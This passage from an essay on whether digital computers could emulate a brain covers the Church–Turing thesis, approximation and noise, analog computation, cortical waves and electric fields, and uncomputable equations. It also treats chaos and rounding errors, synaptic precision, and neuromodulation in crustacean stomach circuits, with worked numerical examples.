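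The first half of this argument is right, but a process that "requires no intelligence" isn't necessarily one that "any fool can do by following rules". Stomach acid breaks down a meal without intelligence and without following instructions. Piccinini argues that psychologists can likewise explain an ability by identifying components and showing how their organisation produces the result, without mentioning procedures. Copeland adds that an unintelligent physical component could in principle produce the values of an uncomputable function. Nobody has found such a component in a brain, but Dennett's argument was supposed to rule one out without empirical evidence.

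In 1980 Judson Webb gave another argument, based on the premises that people have only finitely many internal states and can tell apart only finitely many situations. Together with a few similar conditions, these premises imply that human behaviour is Turing-computable. Webb took the limits from Turing, who imposed them for a reason specific to calculation. A clerk who confuses one step of a calculation with another gets the wrong answer, so the steps must be few enough to keep apart. Piccinini sees no reason to extend the limits to everything else brains do, and notes that neuroscientists' usual equations give a neuron infinitely many possible states. Those equations might be idealisations, but that too would be a discovery about physics or neurons.

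### The modest and bold physical theses

To reach a conclusion about brains, we need a premise about physical systems. Two quite different premises share the name "physical Church–Turing thesis". Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, separates them:

- **The modest thesis:** any function that a physical system computes is Turing-computable.
- **The bold thesis:** any physical process at all is Turing-computable.

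In the modest thesis, a process computes only if a finite observer can use it to find the values of the function they want. Merely watching something unpredictable happen does not count as computing.

There is good evidence for the modest thesis. Every computer built so far computes only Turing-computable functions. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved that the same holds for a broad class of machines with separate parts, provided there is a limit to how small the parts can be and how fast signals can travel. Designs for more powerful machines tend to depend on exotic resources, such as the spacetime near a huge rotating black hole. Neurons are small and close together, and they don't operate in such spacetime, so Piccinini thinks the modest thesis is plausible for any computing they do.

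The word "any" in the modest thesis covers only things that compute, so the thesis applies to the brain only if the brain computes. In that case, a Turing machine can compute anything the brain can, but the thesis doesn't show whether the brain computes.

The bold thesis avoids this problem because it applies to the brain as a physical object. But Piccinini calls the result a "Pyrrhic victory". The usual version of the thesis is false if nature contains any truly random process, and quantities that vary continuously pose a further problem. Even a corrected version would be of little use to someone who hopes to explain thinking as computation. It would be equally true of storms and stomachs, so it wouldn't explain what brains do differently.

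Neither thesis therefore shows that the mind is a kind of computer. The modest one applies to brains only if we already assume that they compute, and the bold one, where it is not false, implies nothing specific to brains.

Substrate independence is in a better position because it needs only step 2. The charge of triviality does not weaken step 2, which can be true of brains even if a Turing machine can also simulate a stomach. The charge of falsehood is more serious, since a thesis with counterexamples cannot support step 2. But the counterexamples apply to the claim that a machine can simulate a physical system exactly, and step 2 does not require exactness.

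### Settling for close enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of the claim that a computer can "simulate" any physical process. An exact simulation computes the same function as the thing it simulates, as when a universal Turing machine simulates another machine. An approximate simulation produces an approximate description of the process, as a weather program does. If every physical process could be simulated in the exact sense, everything in the universe would be a digital computer. In the approximate sense, the claim is trivially true if any error is acceptable, but if errors must be small, whether it is true depends on the case.

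The case that matters here is the brain, and the best argument for step 2 goes like this:

1. Everything in the brain that matters to its functions obeys physical laws that equations could express, including laws that give only probabilities.
2. Given a finite description of the brain's state and of the signals reaching it, a program can solve those equations with errors below any limit we choose in advance.
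3. There is some limit below which errors make no difference to the brain's functions.
4. So some program can reproduce those functions.

The Church–Turing thesis appears nowhere in this argument. Nor does it assume that anyone knows the equations, only that there are some.

A small example shows what the second premise involves. Suppose that the concentration *c* of a transmitter in a synapse falls at a rate proportional to how much is left, so that *dc*/*dt* = −*kc*, with *k* equal to 1 per millisecond. The exact fraction left after one millisecond is 1/*e*, or about 0.368. A Turing machine works in steps, but it can approximate this smooth decline by dividing the millisecond into ten parts and removing a tenth of what is left each time. That gives 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, which is 5% too low. A hundred steps give 0.366, which is half a per cent too low, and a thousand steps cut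 the error to a twentieth of a per cent. Real synapses need more complicated equations, which scientists handle by similar methods. They can also divide space into small cells, give each cell a finite number of states and a rule for updating them, and compare the resulting pattern with observations.

Most neuroscientists already accept the first premise. The second is true of this equation and many others, but no theorem guarantees it for all equations. Piccinini lists randomness, chaos and uncomputable laws as obstacles to approximation, and concludes that on any demanding standard, it is far from true that computers can approximate every physical system. He also points out that whether an approximation is good enough depends on its purpose. Here the program has to do the brain's jobs, which does not require predicting the path of any single molecule.

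The philosopher David Chalmers defended something like the third premise in 1996 by appealing to noise. Random fluctuations are always disturbing the brain, so nothing it does reliably can depend on differences smaller than the fluctuations. If noise swamps everything beyond the tenth decimal place, a program that tracks the brain's state to twenty places would do as well as the brain reliably can.

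Copeland replies that Chalmers gives no argument for a fixed point beyond which extra precision never matters. Precision might always be limited, but the limit might keep shifting, with no finest level. Some program could simulate the system at each level, but there might be no systematic way to find the next program when the noise dropped. In that case, no single program would simulate the system through all its changes. Copeland adds that some mathematical models of networks with limited precision still produce uncomputable functions.

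The reply is logically valid but less convincing as an objection about brains, because it requires a system in which noise can fade without limit. A living brain stays near 37°C, so the random motion of its molecules never comes close to stopping. It is therefore reasonable to assume a fixed lower limit on the noise, though this assumption rests on physics and biology rather than a theorem.

The noise argument has another gap that seems more important in practice. Much of the noise cancels out because it varies up and down, whereas a program's errors may all be in the same direction. The ten-step method above, for example, always clears the transmitter too fast. A brain might cope with synapses that varied at random by 5%, but still behave differently if every synapse cleared its transmitter 5% too fast. Many antidepressants work by slowing the clearance of serotonin, so we know that consistent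 changes of this kind can matter. Taking smaller steps would reduce the error, but to tell when they are small enough, we need to know which differences the brain responds to.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not show that the brain is a computer, since a similar argument would apply to many storms. It also does not show that the brain is digital. The steps in the example belong to the program, and the concentration it tracks may fall smoothly. Nor does the argument show that anyone could run the simulation, because a Turing machine has unlimited time and real computers do not. In the example, every tenfold improvement in accuracy took ten times as many steps, and the most accurate version used a thousand steps to follow one chemical at one synapse for a thousandth of a second.

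### What remains open

The relation between brains and computation allows more positions than most debates acknowledge. Copeland distinguishes five, the first three of which come from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird:

| Is the brain a computing machine? | Could a computer simulate its cognitive activity? |
|---|---|
| Yes, an ordinary one | Yes, a Turing machine could |
| No | Yes, a Turing machine could |
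| No | No, not completely |
| Yes, one that exceeds Turing machines | Only a computer that also exceeds Turing machines |
| No | Only a computer that exceeds Turing machines |

Step 2 holds if either of the first two rows is correct. Searle and the Churchlands disagreed about whether the brain computes, but neither side seriously considered the last two rows. Copeland considers it an open empirical question which functions physical machines could compute, and he holds that nothing known rules out a brain that can do more than a Turing machine.

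Copeland is right that no theorem rules out a brain process that needs more than a Turing machine, but the same is true of many odd claims about the brain. He presents this possibility as a neglected research subject and does not claim that the evidence favours it. Researchers know of no such process, and they already simulate many brain processes with ordinary equations. It is therefore reasonable to think that the second premise of the approximation argument is probably true of brains, though it has not been proved.

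A machine with a limited number of possible states can do only a limited number of things, so a Turing machine could in principle reproduce its behavior by looking up each response in a table. The same method would work for a person if a human life contains only finitely many distinguishable situations and responses. Copeland accepts this but thinks it settles little. Perhaps the table could be filled in only by watching the brain itself, in which case it would not explain how the brain works. We do not treat laptops as lookup tables either, although limited memory makes every laptop strictly a finite automaton.

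The lookup table also shows why a successful simulation might not be enough. Chandaria and colleagues (2026) divide the case for computational functionalism into three claims, each of which someone could accept while rejecting the others: that a Turing machine could simulate the relevant workings of the brain, that physically possible hardware could run the simulation, and that the simulation would keep whatever organisation mental states depend on. They agree with Piccinini that the original Church–Turing thesis does not establish the first claim, which needs a physical thesis that is true at least of the brain. The approximation argument is an attempt to supply such a thesis without making any claim about the rest of the universe. A lookup table for a whole life would match every word and movement, so it would satisfy the first claim if behaviour were all that mattered, but it would be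 far too large to build. And since looking up an entry has almost nothing in common with what a brain does, most people who think that minds depend on internal organisation would deny that the table had a mind.

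## Whether continuous quantities and chaos put the brain beyond digital computers

The approximation argument for step 2 assumed that a program can solve the brain's equations to any accuracy we choose, and that small enough errors make no difference to what the brain does. The first assumption may fail for continuous quantities, because some equations that describe them have solutions no program can compute. The second may fail if the brain is chaotic, because in a chaotic system a tiny error soon grows into a large one. People often express both worries by saying that brains are analog and computers are digital, but "analog" has two meanings, and only one raises these problems.

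### Two meanings of "analog"

In everyday use, an analog quantity is one that varies continuously, like a voltage, which can take any value within a range. In the older sense, an analog computer represents one quantity by another that behaves like it, as a thermometer represents temperature by the length of a column of liquid. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) traces the name to the word "analogy" and gives the example of the MONIAC, a machine that Bill Phillips built in 1949 to model an economy with flowing water. The survey treats the two meanings as independent, since engineers have built machines that are analog in only one of the two senses.

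In *Analog Computation and Representation*, Maley (2020) calls the view that analog computing is essentially about continuity "simply wrong", because some historical analog computers worked in separate steps. A fuel gauge with ten segments also moves in steps, but it is analog because the number of lit segments falls as the tank empties. A display that reads "6.5" is not analog, because its digits don't grow or shrink with the fuel. Some neurons are like the segmented gauge. If a neuron in the skin fires more spikes under a heavier weight, the number of spikes represents the weight in an analog way, even though it can only change by whole spikes.

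Only continuity could put something beyond a digital computer. Being analog in the older sense does not, because a digital computer can easily store the number of lit segments or spikes. The slogan also obscures the difference between two objections, which Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*. The first is that a digital system cannot approximate how the brain interacts with its surroundings. The second, which is an objection to step 4, is that consciousness needs analog processing, so even a successful digital imitation would lack it.

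### Waves that might compute

In 2026, the neuroscientist Earl Miller and two colleagues at MIT, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy, published the most prominent recent theory of analog computing in the brain. When the voltages of many neurons rise and fall together, they form a wave that can travel across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Waves add together where they meet. Two waves of height 1 make a wave of height 2 if they are in step, cancel if they are exactly out of step, and make a wave of height 1.41 if one is a quarter of a cycle behind. The height of the combined wave therefore varies continuously with the timing, as the Picower Institute, where Miller works, explained in its report on his 2025 lecture.

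On this theory, waves of about 15 to 35 cycles per second carry goals and rules, while faster ones carry information from the senses. The slower waves control where and when the faster ones can appear. Miller argues that the brain needs a mechanism like this because it can change tasks in a fraction of a second, and rewiring synapses takes much longer.

Some of the evidence comes from a memory task in which researchers distracted the subjects. One can describe the firing of many neurons as a single point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. After the distraction, this point moved in a circle, back towards where it had been. Technology Networks reports that a physical wave also rotated across the cortex at the same speed. According to Closer To Truth's *Miller's Brain Waves' Analog Organization of Cortex*, the rotation was more complete when the subjects performed the task correctly.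 Further evidence comes from the anaesthetics ketamine and dexmedetomidine, which act on different molecules but change the relative timing of the waves in a similar way as they cause unconsciousness.

These findings link the waves to memory and consciousness, but they don't show that the brain computes by adding waves together. Miller told the Picower Institute that the idea is "a theory" and that his laboratory still has to look for signatures of analog computation. In July 2026, Lyle Muller, John Reynolds and two colleagues offered a rival account. They proposed that the computing depends on the network of synapses that generates the waves, and that this network learns regularities in the world and uses them to make predictions. In the Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026), Reynolds compares this to what is done by large language models, which run on digital computers.

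Even if Miller's theory is right, it does not put the brain beyond a digital computer. A program that tracked only the wiring and the spikes might miss something important, but a program can also calculate the sum of waves, and the height of 1.41 takes one line of trigonometry to work out.

### Electric fields between neurons

Miller also thinks the waves influence neurons directly, through electric fields. Every active neuron creates a weak field in the fluid around it, which slightly shifts the voltage of its neighbours. This effect, called ephaptic coupling, doesn't require a synapse.

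Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, isolated the effect by cutting slices of visual cortex in two and leaving the halves pressed together. No synapse crossed the cut, and each half produced its own slow waves. The researchers then used tiny puffs of glutamate to speed up or slow down the waves on one side. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm on the other side shifted in the same direction, usually over about 17 seconds. The effect disappeared when they turned one half upside down so that the layers no longer lined up, as one would expect of electric fields, which act most strongly on neurons that lie parallel to them.

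The electric fields are weak. *Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* cites slice experiments in which fields began to affect networks at about 0.5 volts per metre, which is about half a millivolt across a neuron one millimetre long. That would not make a resting neuron fire, but it can make a neuron already close to its threshold fire earlier or later, and a network can amplify many such small changes.

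It is less clear how much these fields matter in an intact brain. Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember a target's position for three quarters of a second. They compared models with and without the field acting back on the neurons, and concluded that the field guides the neurons' activity. Nobody altered the fields to see whether the monkeys' memory changed, so *A historical review of ephaptic field research* goes too far in treating this result as direct evidence that the fields help to form memories.

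Programs can include these fields. Rebollo and colleagues reproduced their results in a computer model, and *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* simulated two cortical neurons that had no synapse between them but still altered the timing of each other's spikes. Ephaptic coupling is therefore a reason to make an emulation more detailed, which would probably take more computing power, but not a reason to think emulation is impossible.

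### Equations with uncomputable solutions

A more serious argument comes from mathematics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the equation that describes how waves such as sound spread through space. They found a case in which a program can compute the wave's starting shape to any accuracy, but no program can compute its later shape. So a computer can't approximate every solution to the equations of physics.

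Gandy (1993), in *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions*, discusses a simpler example from Pour-El and Richards's later book. We number all computer programs, run them all a little at a time, and record the order in which they halt. We then draw a curve that rises at position 2<sup>−*j*</sup> in a smooth step less than 2<sup>−*n*</sup> high if program *j* is the *n*th to halt. If program *j* never halts, the curve is flat there.

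A program can compute the height of this curve to within 2<sup>−20</sup> by waiting until twenty programs have halted and drawing their steps, because the later steps together add less than that. But the slope of the curve at position 2<sup>−*j*</sup> is zero if program *j* never halts and at least 4<sup>−*j*</sup> if it does, so anything that could compute the slope accurately could solve the halting problem.

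Gandy shows why a device made of two neighbouring circuits would fail to measure the slope. A changing current in the first circuit produces a current in the second that depends on how fast the first is changing. The first current would follow the curve over time, and an observer would check whether the second was zero at time 2<sup>−*j*</sup>. If program 7 is the thousandth to halt, its step is less than 2<sup>−1000</sup> high, or about 10<sup>−301</sup>, and the first current has to be accurate enough to include it. An engineer could specify the accuracy needed only by knowing how long the halting programs take to show up on the list, and anyone who knew that could run the programs for that long and see which had halted, without the device. Gandy argues that the wave equation fails in the same way. He also claims that no analog machine obeying standard physics will do better, but he offers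 this as a challenge to other designers and not as a theorem.

The brain does not seem to meet the conditions of the Pour-El and Richards result. The result requires a starting wave with detail at every scale, but the brain's chemicals come in whole molecules. If a small region holds a thousand ions, their number cannot differ by 10<sup>−301</sup>.

Computability also depends on the type of equation. Waves can bring together fine details from different directions, whereas diffusion smooths details out. Pour-El and Richards proved that the standard diffusion equation always turns a computable starting state into a computable result. Diffusion carries transmitters across a synapse, and a similar equation describes how voltage spreads along a dendrite. The opening and closing of membrane channels adds terms that this theorem does not cover, but nobody has shown that these terms make a neuron's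 behaviour uncomputable.

Pour-El and Richards also found that their wave is computable if one measures the error by the wave's total energy instead of its height at each point. A receptor or a patch of membrane responds to what happens across a small region, so it is hard to see how a cell could use an uncomputable value at a single point.

### Chaos and the doubling map

Chaos could put the brain beyond digital computers even if every equation is computable. In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that the brain is a complex system that no model describes well enough to reproduce. In their view, the parts of such a system keep changing how they interact, so data from its past do not represent its future. They add that chaos soon makes any prediction useless, because nobody can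 measure the starting state exactly.

The point about data is a problem for learning a model of a person from recordings of their behaviour. It is less of a problem for an emulation based on how cells and molecules work, because those rules stay the same while the brain's connections change. The point about chaos applies to both. If errors in a brain doubled every hundredth of a second, a prediction from a measurement accurate to one part in a million would be useless after twenty doublings, or a fifth of a second. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the prediction by only a tenth of a second.

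Rounding can do more damage than this. The Bernoulli map, one of the simplest chaotic systems, starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a fixed amount, drops any whole number from the result, and repeats. With a multiplier of 2, a start of 1/3 gives 2/3, then 4/3, which becomes 1/3 again, and so on for ever. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101… without end. A computer that keeps four binary places has to store it as 0.0101, or 5/16, and this is what happens next:

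| Step | Exact value | Stored in binary | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.0101 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.1010 | 5/8 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.0100 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.1000 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.0000 | 0 |

Doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part then discards the first digit. An exact number has endless digits to move up, but a computer that stores four digits fills each empty place with a zero, so its value reaches 0 within four steps and stays there. For almost every exact starting number, repeating these steps instead gives values that range over the whole interval from 0 to 1 without repeating. Their long-run average is 1/2, while the computer's is 0.

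Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, showed that other multipliers cause less obvious failures. They took each of the roughly one billion numbers between 0 and 1 that a computer can store in the common 32-bit format, and found the repeating cycle it eventually falls into. From these cycles they calculated the averages a computer would give if it ran forever from every possible start, and compared them with the exact averages. With a multiplier of 4/3, some averages were wrong by as much as 14%. With 3/2, the exact rule has infinitely many cycles, but the computer produced only ten. These errors are more worrying than a collapse to zero because the results look reasonable.

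Coveney, one of the researchers, told Tufts Now (2019) that chaotic behaviour "is richer than any digital computer can capture". Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, uses the result to question whether a digital computer could reproduce a mind, if that requires faithfully reproducing an analog brain's dynamics.

Boghosian and colleagues are right that adding a fixed number of digits does not solve the problem, since the doubling map still ends at zero with 52 binary places instead of four. But a Turing machine is not limited to a fixed number of digits. To find the value after 1,000 doublings, correct to 50 binary places, it needs the first 1,050 binary digits of the starting number, which take up about as much memory as a sentence of text. A longer run needs more digits, and the machine's tape always has room for them. The result therefore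 shows a problem with how people usually program computers, not a limit on what computers can do in principle.

### The same brain on another day

A real emulation would have limited precision and start from imperfect measurements, so if the brain is chaotic, the emulation would soon diverge from what the original would have done. This matters only if an emulation has to reproduce the exact sequence of states the original would have gone through.

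The brain's activity depends partly on chance. Molecules move and ion channels open and close at random, and a spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any transmitter. Michael London and colleagues estimated in 2010 that a single extra spike in a rat's sensory cortex causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. If we could return someone's brain to exactly the same state twice, chance events would soon send it along two different paths, but we would regard both as that person's. An emulation should therefore have to behave as the same brain might have behaved, with the same habits, memories and probability of each response. Weather programs already meet a similar standard. They cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but they can produce realistic storms and seasons.

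This reply answers Landgrebe and Smith's point about prediction, but it doesn't fully answer Boghosian and colleagues. The errors they describe are in the averages, so a program could fail even the looser standard. They add that a computed path can stay close to an exact path and still give the wrong averages, because that exact path may be unusual. The constant zero in the table, for example, is an exact but unusual path of the doubling map.

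Noise can keep the same four-place computer from settling at zero, because it supplies fresh digits. If the computer starts at 0.0101 and fills the last place with a coin toss each time instead of a zero, tosses of 1, 1, 0, 1 give the stored values 0.0101, 0.1011, 0.0111, 0.1110 and 0.1101. These values always stay within 1/16 of the exact path that starts from 0.0101 followed by all the tosses. Because those later digits are random, that path is almost certainly a typical one, with a long-run average of 1/2. (Storing only four places makes the computed average slightly lower.) *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021) uses random disturbances for the same purpose. A brain is closer to the coin-tossing version than to the exact rule, because its noise never stops.

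The noise has to be part of the model, though. *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision* (Ah-Weng and Coveney, 2026) tested a method that needs less computation, in which the computer rounds up or down at random. This does not help with the doubling map, because each doubling is exact and leaves nothing to round. With a multiplier of about 1.618 instead of 2, random rounding made the final error 165 times smaller than ordinary rounding at 24 binary digits, but 2.4 times larger at 11.

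Ah-Weng and Coveney also found that averages often improve for a while before rounding errors make them worse. In one chaotic system at 24 digits, the error was smallest after 95 steps, about two hundred times smaller than in an endless run. They therefore recommend many short runs over a single long one. That is good advice for studying turbulence, but it doesn't help with emulating a person for years, which requires a single long run.

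Rounding may cause less trouble in large systems, though researchers disagree. In 2019, Boghosian and colleagues expected complex systems to have worse problems than the Bernoulli map. Ah-Weng and Coveney are less pessimistic, noting that low-precision arithmetic has worked well in weather and climate models, perhaps because large systems have so many more possible states. As a rough estimate, if rounding sends states to one another more or less at random, a program will usually start repeating itself after about as many steps as the square root of its number of states. For one variable with a billion possible values, that is about 30,000 steps. For a hundred such variables, it is about 10<sup>450</sup>. A brain simulation would have billions of variables, so it is very unlikely to get stuck in a short cycle, though rounding could still bias its averages in other ways.

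### How precise a synapse is

How precise the arithmetic has to be depends partly on how precise the brain is. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated the precision of synapses using a detailed reconstruction of a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same signals, so they should be equally strong if the brain sets synaptic strengths perfectly. Larger synapses are generally stronger, so the team used the size differences within such pairs to estimate how finely the brain controls size. The largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest, and the team could distinguish 26 sizes across that range, or about 4.7 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 26). In 2024, Mohammad Samavat and colleagues revised the analysis with a different statistical method and found 24 sizes, which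 gave between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.

If 26 sizes cover a sixtyfold range in equal proportions, each is about 17% larger than the one below it. A number with 24 binary digits has a rounding error of at most 0.000006%, more than a million times smaller. These estimates come from one part of the rat brain and use size as a stand-in for strength, so other synapses may well be more or less precise. But synaptic strengths would have to be vastly more precise than the estimates suggest for ordinary computer arithmetic to be too coarse to store them. The estimates also count against the idea that brains can compute more than Turing machines by using infinitely precise connection strengths.

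A program needs more than five bits to add up small changes in a synapse's strength, even if the brain cannot hold the total very precisely. If learning strengthened a synapse by 1% at a time, a program that allowed only 26 strengths would round every change away, and the synapse would never get stronger.

Rounding could still bias a simulation in ways that noise does not cancel. Programmers could look for this bias by running an emulation many times at two levels of precision and comparing how often it gives each response. Agreement would be good evidence against bias but not proof, because errors do not always shrink as precision rises. In one of Ah-Weng and Coveney's tests, the long-run error was six times larger with 24 digits than with 23.

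## What neurotransmitters and neuromodulators do beyond passing signals on

A synapse's effect depends only partly on its size. Molecules from other cells can strengthen or weaken the same synapse from one minute to the next, and can change whether the receiving neuron fires single spikes, fires in bursts or falls silent. This raises the questions of whether a program can keep track of these changes, and whether the molecules are so integral to the brain's computation that nothing else could replace them.

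### From release to effect

A transmitter's effect depends on the receptor it binds to, so the same molecule can act at very different speeds. Fast receptors are ion channels. When glutamate binds to one, its pore opens in less than a millisecond, and ions flow through for a few milliseconds.

Slow receptors have no pore. They start a series of reactions inside the cell:

1. The transmitter binds to the outside of the receptor, and the inside of the receptor activates a G protein, a small molecular switch on the inner face of the membrane.
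2. The G protein turns an enzyme on or off. Some G proteins also open potassium channels directly, which takes only tens of milliseconds.
3. The enzyme makes more or less of a messenger, such as cyclic AMP, which spreads through the cell.
4. The messenger activates further enzymes, which attach phosphate groups to channels and receptors and so change how easily they open.
5. If the signal lasts long enough, it can reach the nucleus and change which genes the cell uses.

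One receptor can activate many G proteins, and one enzyme can make many messenger molecules, so a small amount of transmitter can have a large effect. Changes to channels often last for minutes, and changes in gene expression can last for days.

Molecules can also act outside the synapse, which neuroscientists call volume transmission. Dopamine works mainly this way, on slow receptors within about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) of its release site, according to *Computational modelling identifies key determinants of subregion-specific dopamine dynamics in the striatum* (2026). Noradrenaline comes mostly from a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, but their axons branch through most of the brain and release it all along their length. Noradrenaline acts partly through astrocytes.

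Neuropeptides are short chains of amino acids. Neurons store them in larger packets than they use for other transmitters, and usually need a burst of spikes to release them. No pump takes them back up, so they drift until enzymes break them down. Nitric oxide is a gas that cells make on demand. It passes through membranes and can carry a signal from the receiving neuron to the sending one.

The figures below are rough, and those for nitric oxide are disputed.

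| Signal | Distance | Delay | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glutamate or GABA at fast receptors | 0.02 micrometres | Under a millisecond | Milliseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Dopamine | About a micrometre | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Under a second to minutes |
| Noradrenaline | Micrometres from each of many release sites | Tenths of a second to seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Neuropeptides | Micrometres to tens of micrometres | Under a second to many seconds | Seconds to many minutes |
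| Nitric oxide | Under 1 micrometre from one synapse, perhaps 100 from many cells at once | Under a second to seconds | Seconds to minutes |

The longer journeys are slow because the molecules travel by diffusion. A molecule takes roughly *x*²/6*D* to diffuse a distance *x*, where *D* measures how quickly it spreads. If *D* is 100 square micrometres per second, a plausible value for a peptide in brain tissue, the molecule takes about 0.17 seconds to travel 10 micrometres, 4 seconds to travel 50, and almost half an hour to travel a millimetre.

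*Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* explains that dopamine neurons fire between 0.2 and 10 times a second in the background, and in faster bursts when something important or unexpected happens. Neuroscientists traditionally linked the slow firing to a steady background level of dopamine and the bursts to brief peaks, but some now doubt that the division is so sharp, or that a steady level exists at all.

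In *Distinct forms of dopamine transmission control locomotion and learning*, McGregor, Yee and colleagues (2026) eliminated the release that lets dopamine build up in the fluid between cells in the striatum, a region involved in movement and learning. A more local kind of release remained and still activated receptors on the striatum's main neurons. The animals moved less, but the local release was enough to support learning of movements and associations. A program that stored only the average level of dopamine in the striatum would therefore leave out local signals that the brain uses.

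### One circuit, many rhythms

The clearest evidence of what modulators do comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. A cluster of 25 to 30 neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the muscles there. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that its circuits keep working in a dish of salt water much as they do in the animal. One circuit produces the chewing rhythm of the gastric mill, a set of teeth inside the stomach. Another produces the pyloric rhythm, which pumps and filters the chewed food.

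Eve Marder, Ronald Harris-Warrick and others have mapped the connections between neurons in the pyloric circuit. A pacemaker neuron called AB fires in bursts, together with two PD neurons that are electrically coupled to it. Their bursts inhibit the LP and PY neurons, which fire when the inhibition wears off, LP first and then PY. In lobsters the cycle takes about a second and a half.

Modulators reach the ganglion from other nerve centres. When experimenters blocked this supply in lobsters, the rhythm usually stopped. Adding a single modulator to the dish could restart it, but dopamine, serotonin and octopamine each produced a different pattern from the same wiring. The rhythms differed in speed, in how strongly the neurons fired and in which neurons took part.

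Recordings from isolated neurons help explain this. Dopamine silences a PD neuron but makes the AB neuron burst faster and more strongly, even though the two normally fire together. Serotonin has the same effect on AB and none on PD. According to the review *Dopamine*, dopamine changes at least four membrane currents in pyloric neurons, the strength of their synapses, and where on the axon spikes start.

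The circuit does not always depend so heavily on modulators. In *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (2015), Hamood, Haddad and colleagues removed the modulatory inputs in wild-caught crabs. Within 30 minutes the rhythm slowed and the relative timing of the neurons shifted, and these changes persisted. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that moderate doses of several modulators together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* (2025) reports that how recently a crab has eaten changes the hormones in its blood, which affect how the ganglion responds to a peptide.

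So no one could tell from a wiring diagram of this ganglion, however accurate, which rhythm it was producing. Someone who wanted to copy the ganglion would also need to know which modulators were present and what each did to each type of neuron.

### Different circuits, the same rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) examined how precisely the parts of a circuit have to be set to produce a given rhythm. They built a computer model of a simplified pyloric circuit, with three neurons joined by seven synapses. Each neuron came in five or six versions, and each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

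To decide which model circuits worked, the researchers measured 15 features of the real rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A model circuit passed only if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of the model circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed.

Six of the seven synapses in these circuits could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real lobsters. The team then chose one working circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and looked for others that matched it to within 10% on every feature. They found 633, and most of the synapses in these 633 still covered the full range of strengths.

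These were models, and in *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned both the conclusion that real circuits vary so widely and the use of a database of models to show it. There is some direct evidence of variation, because the currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals. Newer models also suggest that circuits can vary widely. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), artificially evolved circuits all fired in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed. But rhythms survive changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own currents, as the title of *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) indicates.

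This gives some support to the approximation argument, which requires some level of error that makes no difference to the brain's functions. A stomach rhythm can persist through changes in synaptic strength far larger than any rounding error. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so a change in one part has to suit the others.

Two circuits can produce the same rhythm but respond differently to dopamine. Prinz and colleagues noted that fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to work properly under modulators. So an emulation adjusted only until its everyday activity looked right might behave differently from the original when it was hungry, frightened or drunk.

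### A modulator as one more variable

A circuit of two neurons is enough to show how a modulator can change what a circuit does, and how a program can reproduce the change. Suppose that neurons A and B excite each other. At each step in time, a neuron's firing rate is

*g* × (*r* − *θ*)

where *r* is the other neuron's rate one step earlier. The threshold *θ* is the rate that *r* has to exceed to have any effect, and the gain *g* is how strongly the neuron responds above that threshold. Rates cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 spikes per second.

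Now add a modulator that raises the gain and lowers the threshold. If its level *m* can be anything from 0 to 1, let *g* = 0.5 + *m* and *θ* = 10 − 5*m*. We make A fire once at 80 spikes per second and then leave the circuit alone:

| Step | Neuron firing | No modulator (*m* = 0) | Half (*m* = 0.5) | Full (*m* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | B | 35 | 72.5 | 100 |
| 2 | A | 12.5 | 65 | 100 |
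| 3 | B | 1.25 | 57.5 | 100 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Without the modulator, the activity dies out after three steps. With half the modulator, it lasts ten steps, and with the full amount, A and B take turns firing forever. The connections are the same in all three cases.

A program that stored only the connections, with a gain of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, would reproduce only the first case correctly. To fix this, we also store *m* and calculate *g* and *θ* from it at every step. If a tenth of the modulator disappears at each step, the program also has to multiply *m* by 0.9. Starting from *m* = 1, the neurons then fire at the full rate for six steps, then more slowly until they stop after the fourteenth.

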